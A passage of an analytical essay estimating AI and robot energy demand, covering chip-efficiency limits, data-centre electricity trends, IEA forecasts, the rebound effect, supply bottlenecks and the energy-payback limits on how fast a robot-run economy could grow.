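More recent estimates differ widely. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* gives a floor of around 100 fJ per operation for ordinary chips, a seventh of what the H100 uses. It cites Ho and colleagues for this figure, but their limit is far lower, and 100 fJ is close to the energy they list for arithmetic in existing chips. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) sets a target of 1 to 100 fJ, but for chips that use new kinds of devices. The 207-fold estimate is optimistic by comparison, at least for current kinds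 of chips.

If the human brain does the equivalent of 1 PFLOP/s on 20 watts, as Carlsmith's middle estimate suggests, it uses 20 fJ per operation and is 36 times as efficient as an H100. A chip at the 3.4 fJ limit could do the same work on 3.4 watts.

### Stacked, optical and reversible chips

Engineers could save energy on moving data by placing memory directly on top of the processor. If fetching a bit from memory took no more energy than moving it across a chip, the energy per bit would fall about eightfold, from 5,000 to 600 fJ. AI chips already use stacks of memory, but beside the processor. Placing them on top concentrates the heat and makes manufacturing harder.

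Light can carry data between chips with less energy than electrical signals. Google's TPU supercomputers have used switches with tiny mirrors to route light between racks since 2021, mainly to work around broken machines. According to the IEA, manufacturers are starting to produce network switches with built-in optical parts, and direct optical links between chips should follow from about 2027 or 2028. These technologies don't change the energy chips use for arithmetic, and nobody knows yet how much electricity they will save across a whole data centre.

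Reversible computing could in principle get below the Landauer limit, because the limit applies only to erasing information. An ordinary circuit that checks whether two inputs are both 1 outputs 0 for three different input pairs, so a 0 doesn't show which pair went in. A reversible circuit would keep enough information to run backwards. It would also charge and drain its wires gradually and recover most of the energy. Running ten times slower cuts the loss roughly tenfold, but doing the same work in the same time then takes ten times as many circuits.

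Ho and colleagues left reversible chips out of their estimate because engineers would have to redesign the circuits to keep the signals synchronized. Owners of today's irreversible chips also have little financial reason to switch. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years, so a reversible chip that needed several times as much hardware would cost far more than it saved.

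### How many doublings efficiency can offset

A hundredfold gain in efficiency offsets about 6.6 doublings of a population, because 2^6.6 is about 100. A 207-fold gain offsets 7.7 doublings, and a thousandfold gain offsets ten. If the number of AI systems doubled every year, a thousandfold gain would delay growth in their electricity use by only ten years.

If chips become 40% more efficient each year, a hundredfold gain takes nearly 14 years. A population that doubled every year would double nearly 14 times in that period, and the gain would offset only about half of those doublings. Software could change this result. If it became ten times as efficient each year, it would offset 3.3 doublings a year, enough to keep up even with Binder's fastest estimate of one doubling every four months. But after three years at that pace, the power a robot's AI needs would fall from 400 watts to 0.4, a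 fiftieth of what a human brain uses. It is hard to be confident that software for human-level work could improve that much.

For robots, the saving depends mainly on how much of the power goes to computing. In the table, the body's power use stays at 1 kilowatt and only the computing becomes more efficient. The last column shows how many times the population could double before the electricity for running it returned to its starting level.

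| Computing per robot | Power now | After a hundredfold gain | After a thousandfold gain | Doublings offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 PFLOP/s | 1.4 kW | 1.004 kW | 1.0004 kW | 0.5 |
| 10 PFLOP/s | 5 kW | 1.04 kW | 1.004 kW | 2.3 |
| 100 PFLOP/s | 41 kW | 1.4 kW | 1.04 kW | 4.9 to 5.3 |
| AI without a body | all computing | one hundredth | one thousandth | 6.6 to 10 |

On Binder's assumptions (first row), even computing that used no energy would offset only half a doubling of the robot population. Saving more would require more efficient bodies. Lifting a 20-kilogram crate by 1.5 metres takes at least 294 joules, so a robot that did this every ten seconds would need 29 watts if its motors were perfect and its limbs weighed nothing. Real robots use far more, so there is plenty of room for improvement. If their motors and gears became as efficient as human muscle, which used 3.3 times less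 energy for the same movements in simulations, the body might need 300 watts. Together with a hundredfold gain in computing efficiency, that would offset 2.2 doublings.

Chemistry also limits how far the energy used to make metals can fall. Separating aluminium from the oxygen in its ore takes at least 8 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, about a seventh of the 55 assumed for the hypothetical humanoid's aluminium. For iron the minimum is about 2 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, compared with the 7 assumed for steel. Recycling avoids this step, but a robot population that doubles every year can't get much of its metal from worn-out robots, because there are so few of them compared with new ones.

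Chip efficiency matters even less when the robot population is growing rapidly, because building robots also takes energy. If the population doubles every year, construction uses 0.45 to 4.5 kilowatts for each existing robot, on top of the 1.4 kilowatts that robot uses to work. A hundredfold gain in the efficiency of the robots' computing would then cut total power by only 7 to 21%.

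## What data-centre electricity use shows

A hundredfold gain in chip efficiency saves no electricity if people respond by running a hundred times as much computing. Data centres are the best available test of how people respond, because they hold a large and growing population of machines that have become far more efficient. For most of the 2010s, efficiency gains almost offset the growth in computing, and electricity use hardly rose. Since then it has climbed quickly. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while global electricity use grew by 3%.

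### Estimating the total

Nobody directly measures the total electricity use of the world's data centres. According to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026), most countries' statistics don't separate AI data centres from the rest. Some owners also publish very little. The IEA, for example, had to work out the electricity use of Amazon's cloud business from figures on its water use.

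The agency's main method is to count equipment. It takes the number of servers that manufacturers ship each year from market-research firms and estimates how many are still in service. Each server's average power is then:

**Average power = (M − I) × u + I**

M is the server's maximum power draw, I is its idle draw, and u is its utilisation, the share of its capacity in use. The agency adds the power used by storage drives and network equipment, then multiplies the total by the data centre's PUE to cover cooling and other overheads.

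Mytton's *How much energy do data centers use?* gives recent values for American servers with two processors of 600 watts at maximum power and 216 watts, or 36% of the maximum, when idle. At 50% utilisation, such a server averages 408 watts. The world's average PUE of 1.38 raises this to 563 watts, or about 4,900 kilowatt-hours a year.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. At 25% utilisation, it falls by 24%. Using the figure of 365 watts for this kind of server from earlier American studies, instead of 600, would lower the result by 39%. The IEA also applies American estimates of servers' power, lifetime and utilisation to the whole world, because it has no better data for most countries.

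Published totals therefore differ widely. Mytton and a colleague reviewed 258 estimates from 46 publications and concluded that only two research groups had credible models of global use. One of those groups put the total at 350 to 500 terawatt-hours in 2021, while the IEA's estimate for 2022 was 240 to 340. *Computing at Sea* (2026) cites a forecast from ABI Research, a firm that puts the 2024 total at 683 terawatt-hours, 64% more than the IEA's 416. In the IEA's central forecast, data centres don't use 683 terawatt-hours until 2028. Some of the gap may be because analysts count different things. The IEA, for example, leaves out the networks that connect data centres to their users, and these networks used another 260 to 360 terawatt-hours in 2022.

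Capacity figures can mislead too. The world's data centres had a capacity of 114 gigawatts in 2025 and would have used 1,000 terawatt-hours running at full power all year. They used less than half of that, so a newly announced one-gigawatt data centre will probably average about half a gigawatt.

### The plateau and its end

Eric Masanet and colleagues, in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), used detailed equipment data to correct earlier studies that had scaled up old energy figures based on growth in data processing. Data centres used about 205 terawatt-hours in 2018, only 6% more than in 2010, according to the summary of their results in AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020). The amount of computing rose by about 550% over the same period, according to *Data centers are more energy efficient than ever* (2020), a post by Hölzle, a senior vice president at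 Google.

Computing work grew by a factor of 6.5 while electricity use grew by a factor of 1.06, so the energy per computation fell by a factor of 6.1. Efficiency improved by 25% a year, which almost offset the 26% annual growth in work. Most of this improvement came from better servers. According to the study, as quoted by IFLScience, a typical server's electricity use per computation fell by a factor of four. The remaining factor of about 1.5 must have come from other changes, such as putting the same work on fewer, busier machines and using less electricity for cooling.

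Companies can't repeat some of those savings. By Mytton's account, cloud companies and firms that rent out data-centre space ran less than 10% of servers in 2010, and by 2023 they ran 74%, so most of the servers that could move to large, efficient buildings have already moved. Idle servers drew 51% of their maximum power in 2014 and 36% in 2023, which leaves less to save by reducing idle power.

Data-centre electricity use began growing again before chatbots became popular. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) dates the rise, of about 12% a year, from 2017 and attributes it to cloud computing, online media and social networks as well as AI. American data centres used about 60 terawatt-hours a year between 2014 and 2016 and 176 in 2023. AI servers used 2 terawatt-hours in 2017 and 40 in 2023, so they account for about a third of the American increase, or somewhat more if their cooling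 is included. By 2025, according to *AI for AI* (2026), American data centres were using more than 200 terawatt-hours a year, or 4.8% of the country's electricity, up from 1.9% in 2018.

The IEA estimates that data centres worldwide used 360 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, 416 in 2024 and 485 in 2025. AI has driven most of the recent growth. Electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, and the agency expects it to reach about 465 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than three times the 2025 level. This implies that they used roughly 150 terawatt-hours in 2025 and 100 in 2024. On those figures, they accounted for 50 of the 69 terawatt-hours added in 2025, and use in all other data centres grew by only about 6%.

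Efficiency kept improving, and AI chips have become more efficient at a faster rate than data centres as a whole did in the 2010s. Electricity use rose because the amount of computing grew even faster.

### The rebound effect

When efficiency makes a service cheaper, people tend to use more of it, which cancels part of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. If the extra use outweighs the saving, total consumption rises. This is the Jevons paradox, named after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

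Whether total use rises or falls depends on the elasticity of demand, *ε* (epsilon), which is the percentage by which use rises when the cost falls by 1%. Suppose that a task takes *k* watt-hours and that its cost falls in step with k. Use is then proportional to k^(−ε), and multiplying by the energy per task gives:

**Total energy = constant × k^(1 − ε)**

When tasks become more efficient, total energy use falls if the elasticity is below 1 and rises if it is above 1.

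For example, suppose people run 100 billion AI tasks a year at 10 watt-hours each, using 1 terawatt-hour in total, and an improvement then halves both the energy and the cost of a task. If nobody ran more tasks, the total would fall to 0.5 terawatt-hours. With an elasticity of 0.5, use rises 1.41-fold and the total falls only to 0.71 terawatt-hours, so the rebound cancels 41% of the saving. With an elasticity of 1.5, use rises 2.83-fold and the total increases to 1.41 terawatt-hours.

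The rebound is much weaker if a new chip saves only electricity. An H100 chip costs about ten times as much to buy as to power for five years. If a new chip did the same work for the same price on half the electricity, each task would cost only 4.5% less. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, use would rise by 7%, and total energy would fall to 0.54 terawatt-hours. AI's efficiency gains can cause a larger rebound because many also save hardware. Software that doubles the number of answers from each chip halves both the chip cost and the electricity cost per answer.

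The elasticity is hard to measure because demand for computing also changes for other reasons. In the 2010s, computing rose 6.5-fold while the energy per computation fell 6.1-fold, which looks like an elasticity of about 1. But smartphones and streaming video would have created new work for data centres even if the energy per computation had not fallen, so the response to efficiency alone was probably weaker.

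Recent figures for AI suggest a stronger response. The IEA reported in April 2026 that the major AI companies' active users had tripled and their revenue had grown fivefold over the previous year. When total spending on something rises even though its price has fallen, use must have grown by a larger factor than the price fell. That would mean an elasticity above 1 if only the price had changed, but AI models also became more capable during the year. People might have spent more on better models even if prices had stayed the same.

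### More users and harder tasks

Short AI text replies use very little of data centres' electricity. The IEA calculates that answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI text reply would take less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. A high-resolution image may take ten times as much energy as a short reply, and a video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much.

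AI agents also use far more energy because they run the model many times for each request. An agent makes a plan, uses other software, reads the results, checks its work and often tries again. The IEA estimates that an agent task uses 50 watt-hours, compared with 0.05 for a short reply. The agent figure assumes four to six successive calls to a model that reasons before it answers. It covers only the AI chips, and the agency presents it as a rough guide because agents vary so much.

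If a billion people each asked an AI for ten short replies a day, the chips running it would use about 0.2 terawatt-hours a year. If each person gave an AI agent ten tasks a day, the chips would use about 180 terawatt-hours, more than all AI-focused data centres used in 2025. A tenfold gain in efficiency would cut this to about 18 terawatt-hours, but only if people didn't give their agents more or harder work.

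The figures for 2025 fit this pattern. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity, even though the energy needed for a given task has recently been falling at least tenfold a year, by the IEA's estimate. With a tenfold fall, they would have had to do the equivalent of 15 times as many of the previous year's tasks to use that much electricity. The number of users tripled, so work per user would have risen fivefold. This calculation is rough, because AI data centres also train models and the tenfold fall doesn't apply to every task. But it suggests that heavier use per person contributed at least as much as growth in the number of users.

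Agents also remove one natural limit on demand. A person can read only so many replies in a day, but the IEA notes that agents may run continuously, so their computing no longer depends on how much attention people can give them. The number of agents would then depend on whether their work was worth more than it cost, as with the uploads in Hanson's argument.

Companies also tend to use more capable models than a task needs. The IEA attributes this to competition and users' expectations. Using smaller models for simple work would save a great deal of electricity, but a company that did so might lose customers to a rival whose AI seemed more capable.

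### Whether demand could level off again

The plateau of the 2010s came as a surprise, and something similar could happen with AI. Most people may soon have all the chatbot replies they want. If agents then found fewer new kinds of work each year while software kept improving tenfold, electricity use would fall quickly. Mytton points to smaller models and to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained a leading model for about $5.6 million in computing time, far less than others had needed. (That figure leaves out much of the full cost, such as earlier experiments.)

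The IEA's High Efficiency case is a milder version of this idea. It assumes the same demand for AI as the agency's central forecast, but developers use smaller, more efficient models. Data centres then consume 15% less electricity in 2035 than in the central forecast, though still twice as much as in 2025. Part of the reduction comes from moving computing onto phones and other devices, whose electricity use isn't included in data-centre statistics, so the overall saving is smaller.

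Growth that levels off often follows a logistic curve, in which the growth rate falls as the total nears a ceiling:

**g = r × (1 − E / K)**

Here E is current electricity use, K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate when use is still very small. When use is at a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 90% of r, so early figures give almost no information about where the ceiling is. In *The growth the AI industry wants is disastrous for climate change*, Vanderbauwhede fitted logistic curves to the IEA's cases. The match was imperfect, and Vanderbauwhede suspects the logistic model is the better one. But every logistic curve levels off, so fitting one can't show that demand will.

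Investors could stop the growth in data-centre electricity use before users have all the AI they want. The IEA estimates that the data centres in its central forecast will cost $3.9 trillion between 2026 and 2030, more than AI companies can pay for out of their own funds. The stock-market value of the largest cloud companies and chip designers rose by trillions of dollars in 2025, then stalled between October 2025 and February 2026 as investors began to worry about returns. If investors cut their spending, electricity use would level off because new data centres no longer paid for themselves, even though people might still want more AI at a lower price.

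### Forecasts

In April 2026 the IEA published four cases for the world's data centres. It describes the figures for 2035 as exploratory.

| Case | Main assumptions | 2030 (TWh) | 2035 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Shipments of AI chips rise 2.2-fold from 2025 to 2030 | 945 | 1,193 |
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption of AI; supply shortages ease | 1,008 | 1,637 |
| High Efficiency | Same demand as in the base case; more efficient AI | 868 | 1,013 |
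| Headwinds | Slower adoption, less investment and local obstacles | 833 | 942 |

Even in the lowest case, electricity use nearly doubles between 2025 and 2035. The Headwinds case is lower than the High Efficiency case in both years, so in the agency's projections weak demand saves more electricity than better technology does. In the base case, growth slows from 14% a year before 2030 to 5% afterwards. Until 2030, shortages of grid connections, turbines and memory chips keep the base and Lift-Off cases close together.

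The agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, gives a slightly higher projection for 2030. In its Stated Policies Scenario, which follows the policies governments have adopted or announced, data centres use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours that year, according to *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (Euronews, 2026) and *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026). This is 6% above the April base case and almost equal to the Lift-Off case.

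Other forecasters expect similar growth rates but start from different totals. ABI Research projects 1,479 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 14% growth a year from its higher starting point. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) models each of the leading AI companies and projects that their combined use will rise from 118 terawatt-hours in 2024 to between 239 and 295 in 2030, or 13 to 17% a year. The agreement on growth rates may be weaker evidence than it seems, because Mytton's review found that many estimates draw on the same private market data.

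Forecasts for the United States cover a wider range. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) cites one estimate that data centres will use 6.7 to 12% of the country's electricity by 2028, and another of 9 to 17% by 2030. The high end of each range is more than 1.7 times the low end, even though the forecasts look only a few years ahead.

Past forecasts have missed by more than that. Mytton cites a peer-reviewed article from 2015 which predicted that data centres would use 1,200 terawatt-hours by 2020. Estimates for 2021 and 2022 range from 240 to 500, so the prediction was between two and five times too high. Extrapolating the slow growth of 2010 to 2018 would have produced an underestimate of only 216 terawatt-hours for 2025, less than half the actual figure.

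Data centres' electricity use cannot keep growing at today's rates for long. The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026). At 17% a year, data centres would use that much in about 26 years, and twice that amount less than five years after that. At 50% a year, AI-focused data centres alone would reach the 2025 world total in about 13 years. These rates don't show whether growth would slow because users were satisfied, investors became cautious or power stations ran short.

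### From data centres to robots

Data centres are good evidence of how owners of productive machines behave. Their owners could have used better chips to do the same work with less electricity, but they bought more chips because they expected the extra work to be profitable. Robot owners would face a similar choice. A robot's physical work, like an AI agent's work, doesn't need a person's constant attention.

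More efficient motors would cause little rebound in robot numbers, though, because electricity costs less than 1% of the value of a robot's work on Binder's assumptions. Cheaper robots would increase purchases far more. Better chips do little to reduce the electricity a robot's body uses, so robots' total electricity use would probably grow faster than servers' if both multiplied at the same rate.

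Electricity records also leave out construction. A data centre's bill covers only the power to run its machines, or N × p in the accounting formula for robots, because other companies use the energy to make the chips and buildings. Vanderbauwhede estimated that, in the worst case, manufacturing servers and building data centres emits about as much greenhouse gas as running the servers, assuming that servers last three years. Emissions aren't a direct measure of energy, but the result suggests that construction could use about as much energy as operation when growth is fast and lifetimes are short.

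Electricity use by AI-focused data centres is growing at 50% a year and so doubles in 1.7 years, which is within the range of doubling times Binder estimates for an economy run by robots. But these data centres used only about 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, and the rest of the economy supplied their chips, steel, generators and money. A small industry can grow quickly by taking supplies from larger ones. A robot population that had become most of the economy would have to expand all those supplying industries itself.

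### Energy demand from AI-driven growth

AI can also raise energy use outside data centres. If it makes people more productive, they will earn more and may drive, build and manufacture more. The OECD estimated that AI could make world GDP 1.3 to 3.8% higher by 2035 than it would be without AI. It began with experiments on how much AI helps people with particular tasks, scaled the gains up to whole industries, and traced their effects on other industries and through trade.

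The IEA put these results into its energy models and found that world energy demand would be 0.9 to 2.6% higher in 2035. That is 6 to 19 exajoules, or roughly between the annual energy use of the United Kingdom and that of Japan. The summary of the agency's report gives the increase as 1 to 4%, which looks like the GDP range rounded to whole numbers. The 4% figure doesn't fit the chapter's totals, because 19 exajoules is 2.6% of demand and 4% would be about 29.

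Energy demand rises less than GDP because AI adds most to office work and other services, which use little energy per dollar. In rich countries, energy use per person has fallen by 15% since the mid-2000s while GDP per person has risen by a quarter. Poorer countries still use more energy as they grow. Worldwide, GDP has grown by an average of 3.3% a year since 2000 and energy demand by 1.9%.

Even so, this extra growth could add more to energy demand than the data centres themselves. In the base case, data centres use 1,193 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2035, which is 4.3 exajoules (or more, counting the heat that power stations waste when they burn fuel). But the IEA estimates that companies could save about 14 exajoules a year by 2035 if they widely adopted existing AI tools for running factories, buildings and transport. People might then use more energy services because they would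 be cheaper. The agency doesn't add these figures together because some are much less certain than others, so it isn't clear whether AI would raise or lower energy demand overall.

These estimates cover AI that helps people do their present jobs, not robots that build factories, and in Binder's economy construction and machinery make up over a third of output. Growth is also much slower in these estimates. In the OECD's highest case, AI adds 3.8% to world GDP over about ten years, while an economy that doubled every year would grow by that much in twenty days.

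## How fast energy supply could grow, and where it would stop

The industries that supply data centres with chips, transformers and power are struggling to keep up with the growth of AI. Robots would need much of the same equipment in far larger amounts, so these delays give some idea of what would slow the growth of robot populations.

### Shortages, queues and permits

The IEA reports that orders for gas turbines, the engines in gas-fired power stations, rose 70% in 2025. It also expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, to last until at least the end of 2027. *The IEA Weighs in* (2026), a newsletter's summary of the agency's findings, lists waits of one to two years for high-end memory, two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines.

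Much of a five-year wait is spent in a queue, and a manufacturer that doubled its output would clear the same queue in half the time. But the newsletter expects turbine, transformer and memory makers to expand existing factories modestly and build few new ones. Their caution makes sense if they think the boom may end before a new factory pays for itself.

Data centres also have to wait for grid connections. After studying where companies planned to build, the IEA estimated in 2025 that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the capacity due by 2030. Some American developers hope to avoid the wait by burning gas on site. They have proposed 70 gigawatts of onsite power but are building only 5.6, according to *The IEA Weighs in*. The IEA calculates that an onsite gas plant has to be 30 to 70% larger than the demand it serves, because an AI data centre's demand can swing by more than half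 its rated power within a second. Gas plants also need turbines, which are scarce.

Many data centre projects are running late. Of 110 due to open in 2025, 26% fell behind schedule and developers quietly changed the dates of 10%, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). The figures come from the research firm Sightline Climate, which expected 30 to 50% of the projects due in 2026 to be delayed. Latitude Media (2026) reported from the same research that developers had planned at least 16 gigawatts for 2026 but were building only 5. Up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction in February, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), and construction typically takes 12 to 18 months.

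Local opposition has stopped other projects altogether. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) found that developers cancelled at least $260 billion of American data-centre investment in the first nine months of the year after sustained opposition. Half of that was cancelled in the third quarter. Only about 60% of projects disclose their cost, so the true total is probably higher.

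Other counts differ. The research firm Relae found 16 cancellations worth $64 billion in the third quarter, up from seven cancellations a year earlier. Of the 16, local governments formally refused seven, zoning bans stopped four and developers withdrew five, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). Data Center Watch, which also counts delayed projects, found at least 75 projects worth more than $130 billion in the first quarter (Fortune, 2026) and 45 worth $68 billion in the second (TechSpot, *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*, 2026).

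The boom continues despite these losses. Heatmap News expects the largest technology companies to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026, and a developer refused in one county can apply in another. But the political risk is growing. Wilden (2026), in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*, reports an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia that 191 gigawatts of planned American capacity face new risk after November's midterm elections. That is more than the capacity of all the world's data centres in 2025.

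Developers have also cancelled planned power plants. Bisnow's *Nearly 2,000 U.S. Power Projects Nixed This Year* (2025) cites a count of 1,891 American projects cancelled in 2025, with a combined capacity equal to about a quarter of what the country already has. Solar, wind and other clean-energy projects were 93% of them. The loss of supply is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because developers often propose more plants than they expect to build.

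The table separates the physical causes of delay from the human ones.

| Delay | Physical cause | Human cause |
|---|---|---|
| Turbines, transformers and memory | Too few factories | Manufacturers reluctant to expand |
| Grid connections | Lines and substations take time to build | Permits and badly managed queues |
| Construction | Too few skilled workers | Planning decisions |
| Local opposition | None | Refusals, zoning bans and withdrawals |
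| Finance | None | Investors' doubts about returns |

Robots could reduce most of the physical causes by building factories and power lines. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, lists skilled labour among the shortages that threaten even big technology companies' projects. But officials would still have to grant planning permission. If every new power station needed a permit, supply could double each year only if officials approved twice as much new capacity as the year before.

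### The payback limit

Even with all permits granted, a power source can't multiply faster than its own output allows. Its energy payback time, T, is how long it must run to produce as much energy as it took to build. For example, a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules (million joules) to make and produces 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days.

Suppose that N panels supply all the energy for making more panels. Each produces P units of energy a year and takes E units to build. To grow at rate g, the owners must build g × N panels a year, which takes g × N × E units of energy. They have only N × P units to spend, so g can't exceed P / E. Since T is E / P, this means:

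**g ≤ 1 / T**

The doubling time is therefore at least 0.69 × T, or about a week for the ten-day panel. If a share *s* of the energy goes to other uses and a share *d* of the panels wears out each year, the limit becomes:

**g ≤ (1 − s) / T − d**

The limit applies once an energy source has to supply most of the energy for its own growth. Solar manufacturers that run their factories on coal power can grow faster than the limit.

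In Part 4 of his series, Binder calculates payback times for whole industries from the US input-output tables. An industry's payback time is how long new capacity must run to produce as much of the industry's own product as was used to build that capacity. He assumes that robots do all the work and factories operate at emergency levels. He calculates payback times for both today's mix of fuels and an economy that runs entirely on electricity from large solar farms.

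| Industry | With today's fuels | All-electric, using solar |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| Maximum growth rate of the whole economy | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |

Electricity has a short payback time today because most of the energy used to build power stations comes directly from burning fuel, which the electricity figure doesn't count. In the all-electric economy, electricity has to supply that energy too, and solar farms need more equipment than gas plants for the same output. With a payback time of 1.6 years, electricity supply can double at most once every 1.1 years. Including every other industry raises the minimum doubling time for the whole economy to about 1.4 years, not counting construction delays.

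Solar power is growing more slowly than its energy payback time allows. The world's solar capacity has recently doubled about every three years, which is a growth rate of 0.23 a year. With a payback time of 1.57 years, that growth uses energy equal to about 36% of the panels' output (0.23 × 1.57). Solar power could grow faster, but that would leave less energy for everything else.

### How long oil would last

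Today's fuels would allow faster growth than solar power, but oil would soon run short. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels of oil, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that a third of the oil extracted, or about 500 billion barrels, went into building today's factories, roads, machines and other capital. Quadrupling this capital would mean building three more copies of it, which at 500 billion barrels each would use up the remaining oil and leave none for cars or aircraft. An economy that doubled every 1.2 years would quadruple its capital in 2.4 years.

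Natural gas would last longer, because people have extracted only about 16% of the recoverable total. Binder expects gas to run short when the capital stock is about eight to ten times its present size. Coal could support many times more growth, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate.

These limits assume today's production methods. One reader pointed out that factories can turn coal or gas into liquid fuel, and Binder agreed that oil has plenty of substitutes. An oil shortage would therefore change how a robot economy got its energy and probably slow its growth, but would not necessarily end that growth.

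### A solar grid that lasts one year

Most of the material in a solar panel helps it survive outdoors for 25 years, which would be wasteful if energy supply doubled every few months. Binder therefore designs a solar power system to last only one year, using as little material as possible.

The panel is a plastic film about as thick as a human hair, which machines unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. Two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light well even when very thin, turn sunlight into electricity. A square metre weighs 100 grams and takes 4.1 megajoules to make. In a sunny place it supplies 40 watts on average, counting nights, so it takes 28 hours to generate the energy used to make the panel alone.

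The rest of the system takes much more energy to build. Batteries store power for the night, and wires carry it to where people or machines need it. For a system with batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, Binder's figures give these payback times:

| Part | Days to pay back |
|---|---|
| Panels | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and power line | 6.6 |
| Batteries | 2.0 |
| Whole system | 10.4 |

The panels take longer than 28 hours here because the system needs extra ones to make up for battery losses. Distance has the largest effect, raising the payback time from four days with no line to 28 days with a 3,000-kilometre line. Factories next to the panels could therefore grow faster than distant ones.

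Better manufacturing could reduce these times, but the best steel and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that chemistry allows. Even if every material were made with that minimum, the system with a 1,000-kilometre line would take 3.4 days to generate as much energy as was used to make it.

### Adding the factories

The ten-day figure excludes the energy used to build the factories that make the panels, wires and batteries. That energy adds more per panel when the economy grows quickly, because most factories are then new and have produced little, whereas in a slow-growing economy it is spread over decades of output.

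Binder uses an aluminium smelting cell as an example. Building it takes 2.6 terajoules (trillion joules), and the aluminium it makes in a year takes about 62 terajoules to produce. After 16 days, the energy that has gone into its aluminium equals the energy that went into the cell. He made similar estimates for 36 production steps and found that the payback time, in days, is about 10.4 + 154 × g, where g is the growth rate per day. The fastest possible growth rate is 1 divided by this payback time, so:

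**g × (10.4 + 154 × g) = 1**

The solution is a growth rate of 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Allowing time to make materials and build factories lengthens this to 16 days. Binder tried versions with and without batteries, and with the factories either next to the panels or 1,000 kilometres away. In every version, the fastest doubling took between about ten days and a month, even with up to 12 days for transport between production steps. As a check, he repeated the calculation with as much factory equipment per unit of output as today's industries use, and got a doubling time of 32 days.

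These are minimum times for the energy system, and the whole economy could take longer. Binder thinks mines and smelters could probably keep up, but he is less sure about chips, robots and vehicles, which have longer supply chains. When he makes energy free in his model of today's economy, the maximum growth rate rises only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because steelworks and machine-tool makers then limit it.

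### What the design still needs

The most important missing part is the panel. Small laboratory cells with two perovskite layers have turned 28% of sunlight into electricity, and Binder assumes 25% for full-sized panels. No company makes such panels on a large scale, and they would have to survive a year of rain and dust behind very thin protective layers.

The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They need a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, far short of the 8,760 in a year. Binder's fallback is a simpler catalyst, which would lower the share of stored energy the batteries return from about 55% to 50%. A failure of the first catalyst would therefore matter much less than a failure of the panels.

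The speed also depends on robots that don't exist yet. They would have to put up pylons, finish most factories within two or three weeks and keep materials moving with little waiting. Binder's lorries, for example, would make up for the energy used to build them in 38 days, compared with about two years for today's trucking industry, partly because they would never stop working. Claude estimated the factories' size and construction time by calculation, not from experience. Even if the minimum doubling time were ten times longer, it would still be less than a year.

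### From doublings to years

At such speeds, a robot economy could quickly reach the limits of its energy supply. Binder starts from 18 terawatts (trillion watts), roughly the world's present energy use including what power stations lose as heat. The table shows how long energy use would take to reach various limits if it doubled every 1.2 years, as in his calculation with construction delays, or grew by 2% a year.

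| Limit | Terawatts | Doublings | At one per 1.2 years | At 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panels on 1% of land | 60 | 1.7 | 2 years | 60 years |
| Panels covering the Sahara | 370 | 4.4 | 5 years | 150 years |
| New heat of 2 watts per square metre | 1,000 | 5.8 | 7 years | 200 years |
| Panels on all land | 6,000 | 8.4 | 10 years | 290 years |
| New heat that boils water at the surface | 220,000 | 13.6 | 16 years | 480 years |
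| The Sun's whole output | 380 trillion | 44 | 53 years | 1,550 years |

Solar power from all land would supply some 330 times today's energy use. That is about 730 kilowatts for each living person, not far below the 1,000 kilowatts that Shulman suggested as the Earth's limit. Nobody could build this much, since it would mean covering every farm, forest, city and ice sheet, and Binder's 40 watts per square metre assumes that every place is sunny. But a lower limit would only slightly change when growth stops. If people left half the land alone, the economy would reach the limit one doubling, or 1.2 years, earlier. Covering the oceans as well as all the land would add fewer than two doublings.

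### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. A thousand terawatts of new heat, spread over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, is about 2 watts per square metre. The 18 terawatts people use today is less than 0.04 watts per square metre. The carbon dioxide that people have added to the air since 1750 traps a little over 2 watts per square metre. A thousand terawatts of new heat would therefore eventually warm the planet by about 1.5°C, on top of any warming from greenhouse gases. Unlike carbon dioxide, which stays in the air for centuries, the machines would stop adding heat as soon as they were switched off.

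The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, and a warmer surface radiates more. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, and sunlight warms the planet by an average of about 240 watts per square metre. If machines add q watts per square metre, the surface temperature in kelvin is roughly:

**T = 288 × ((240 + q) / 240)^(1/4)**

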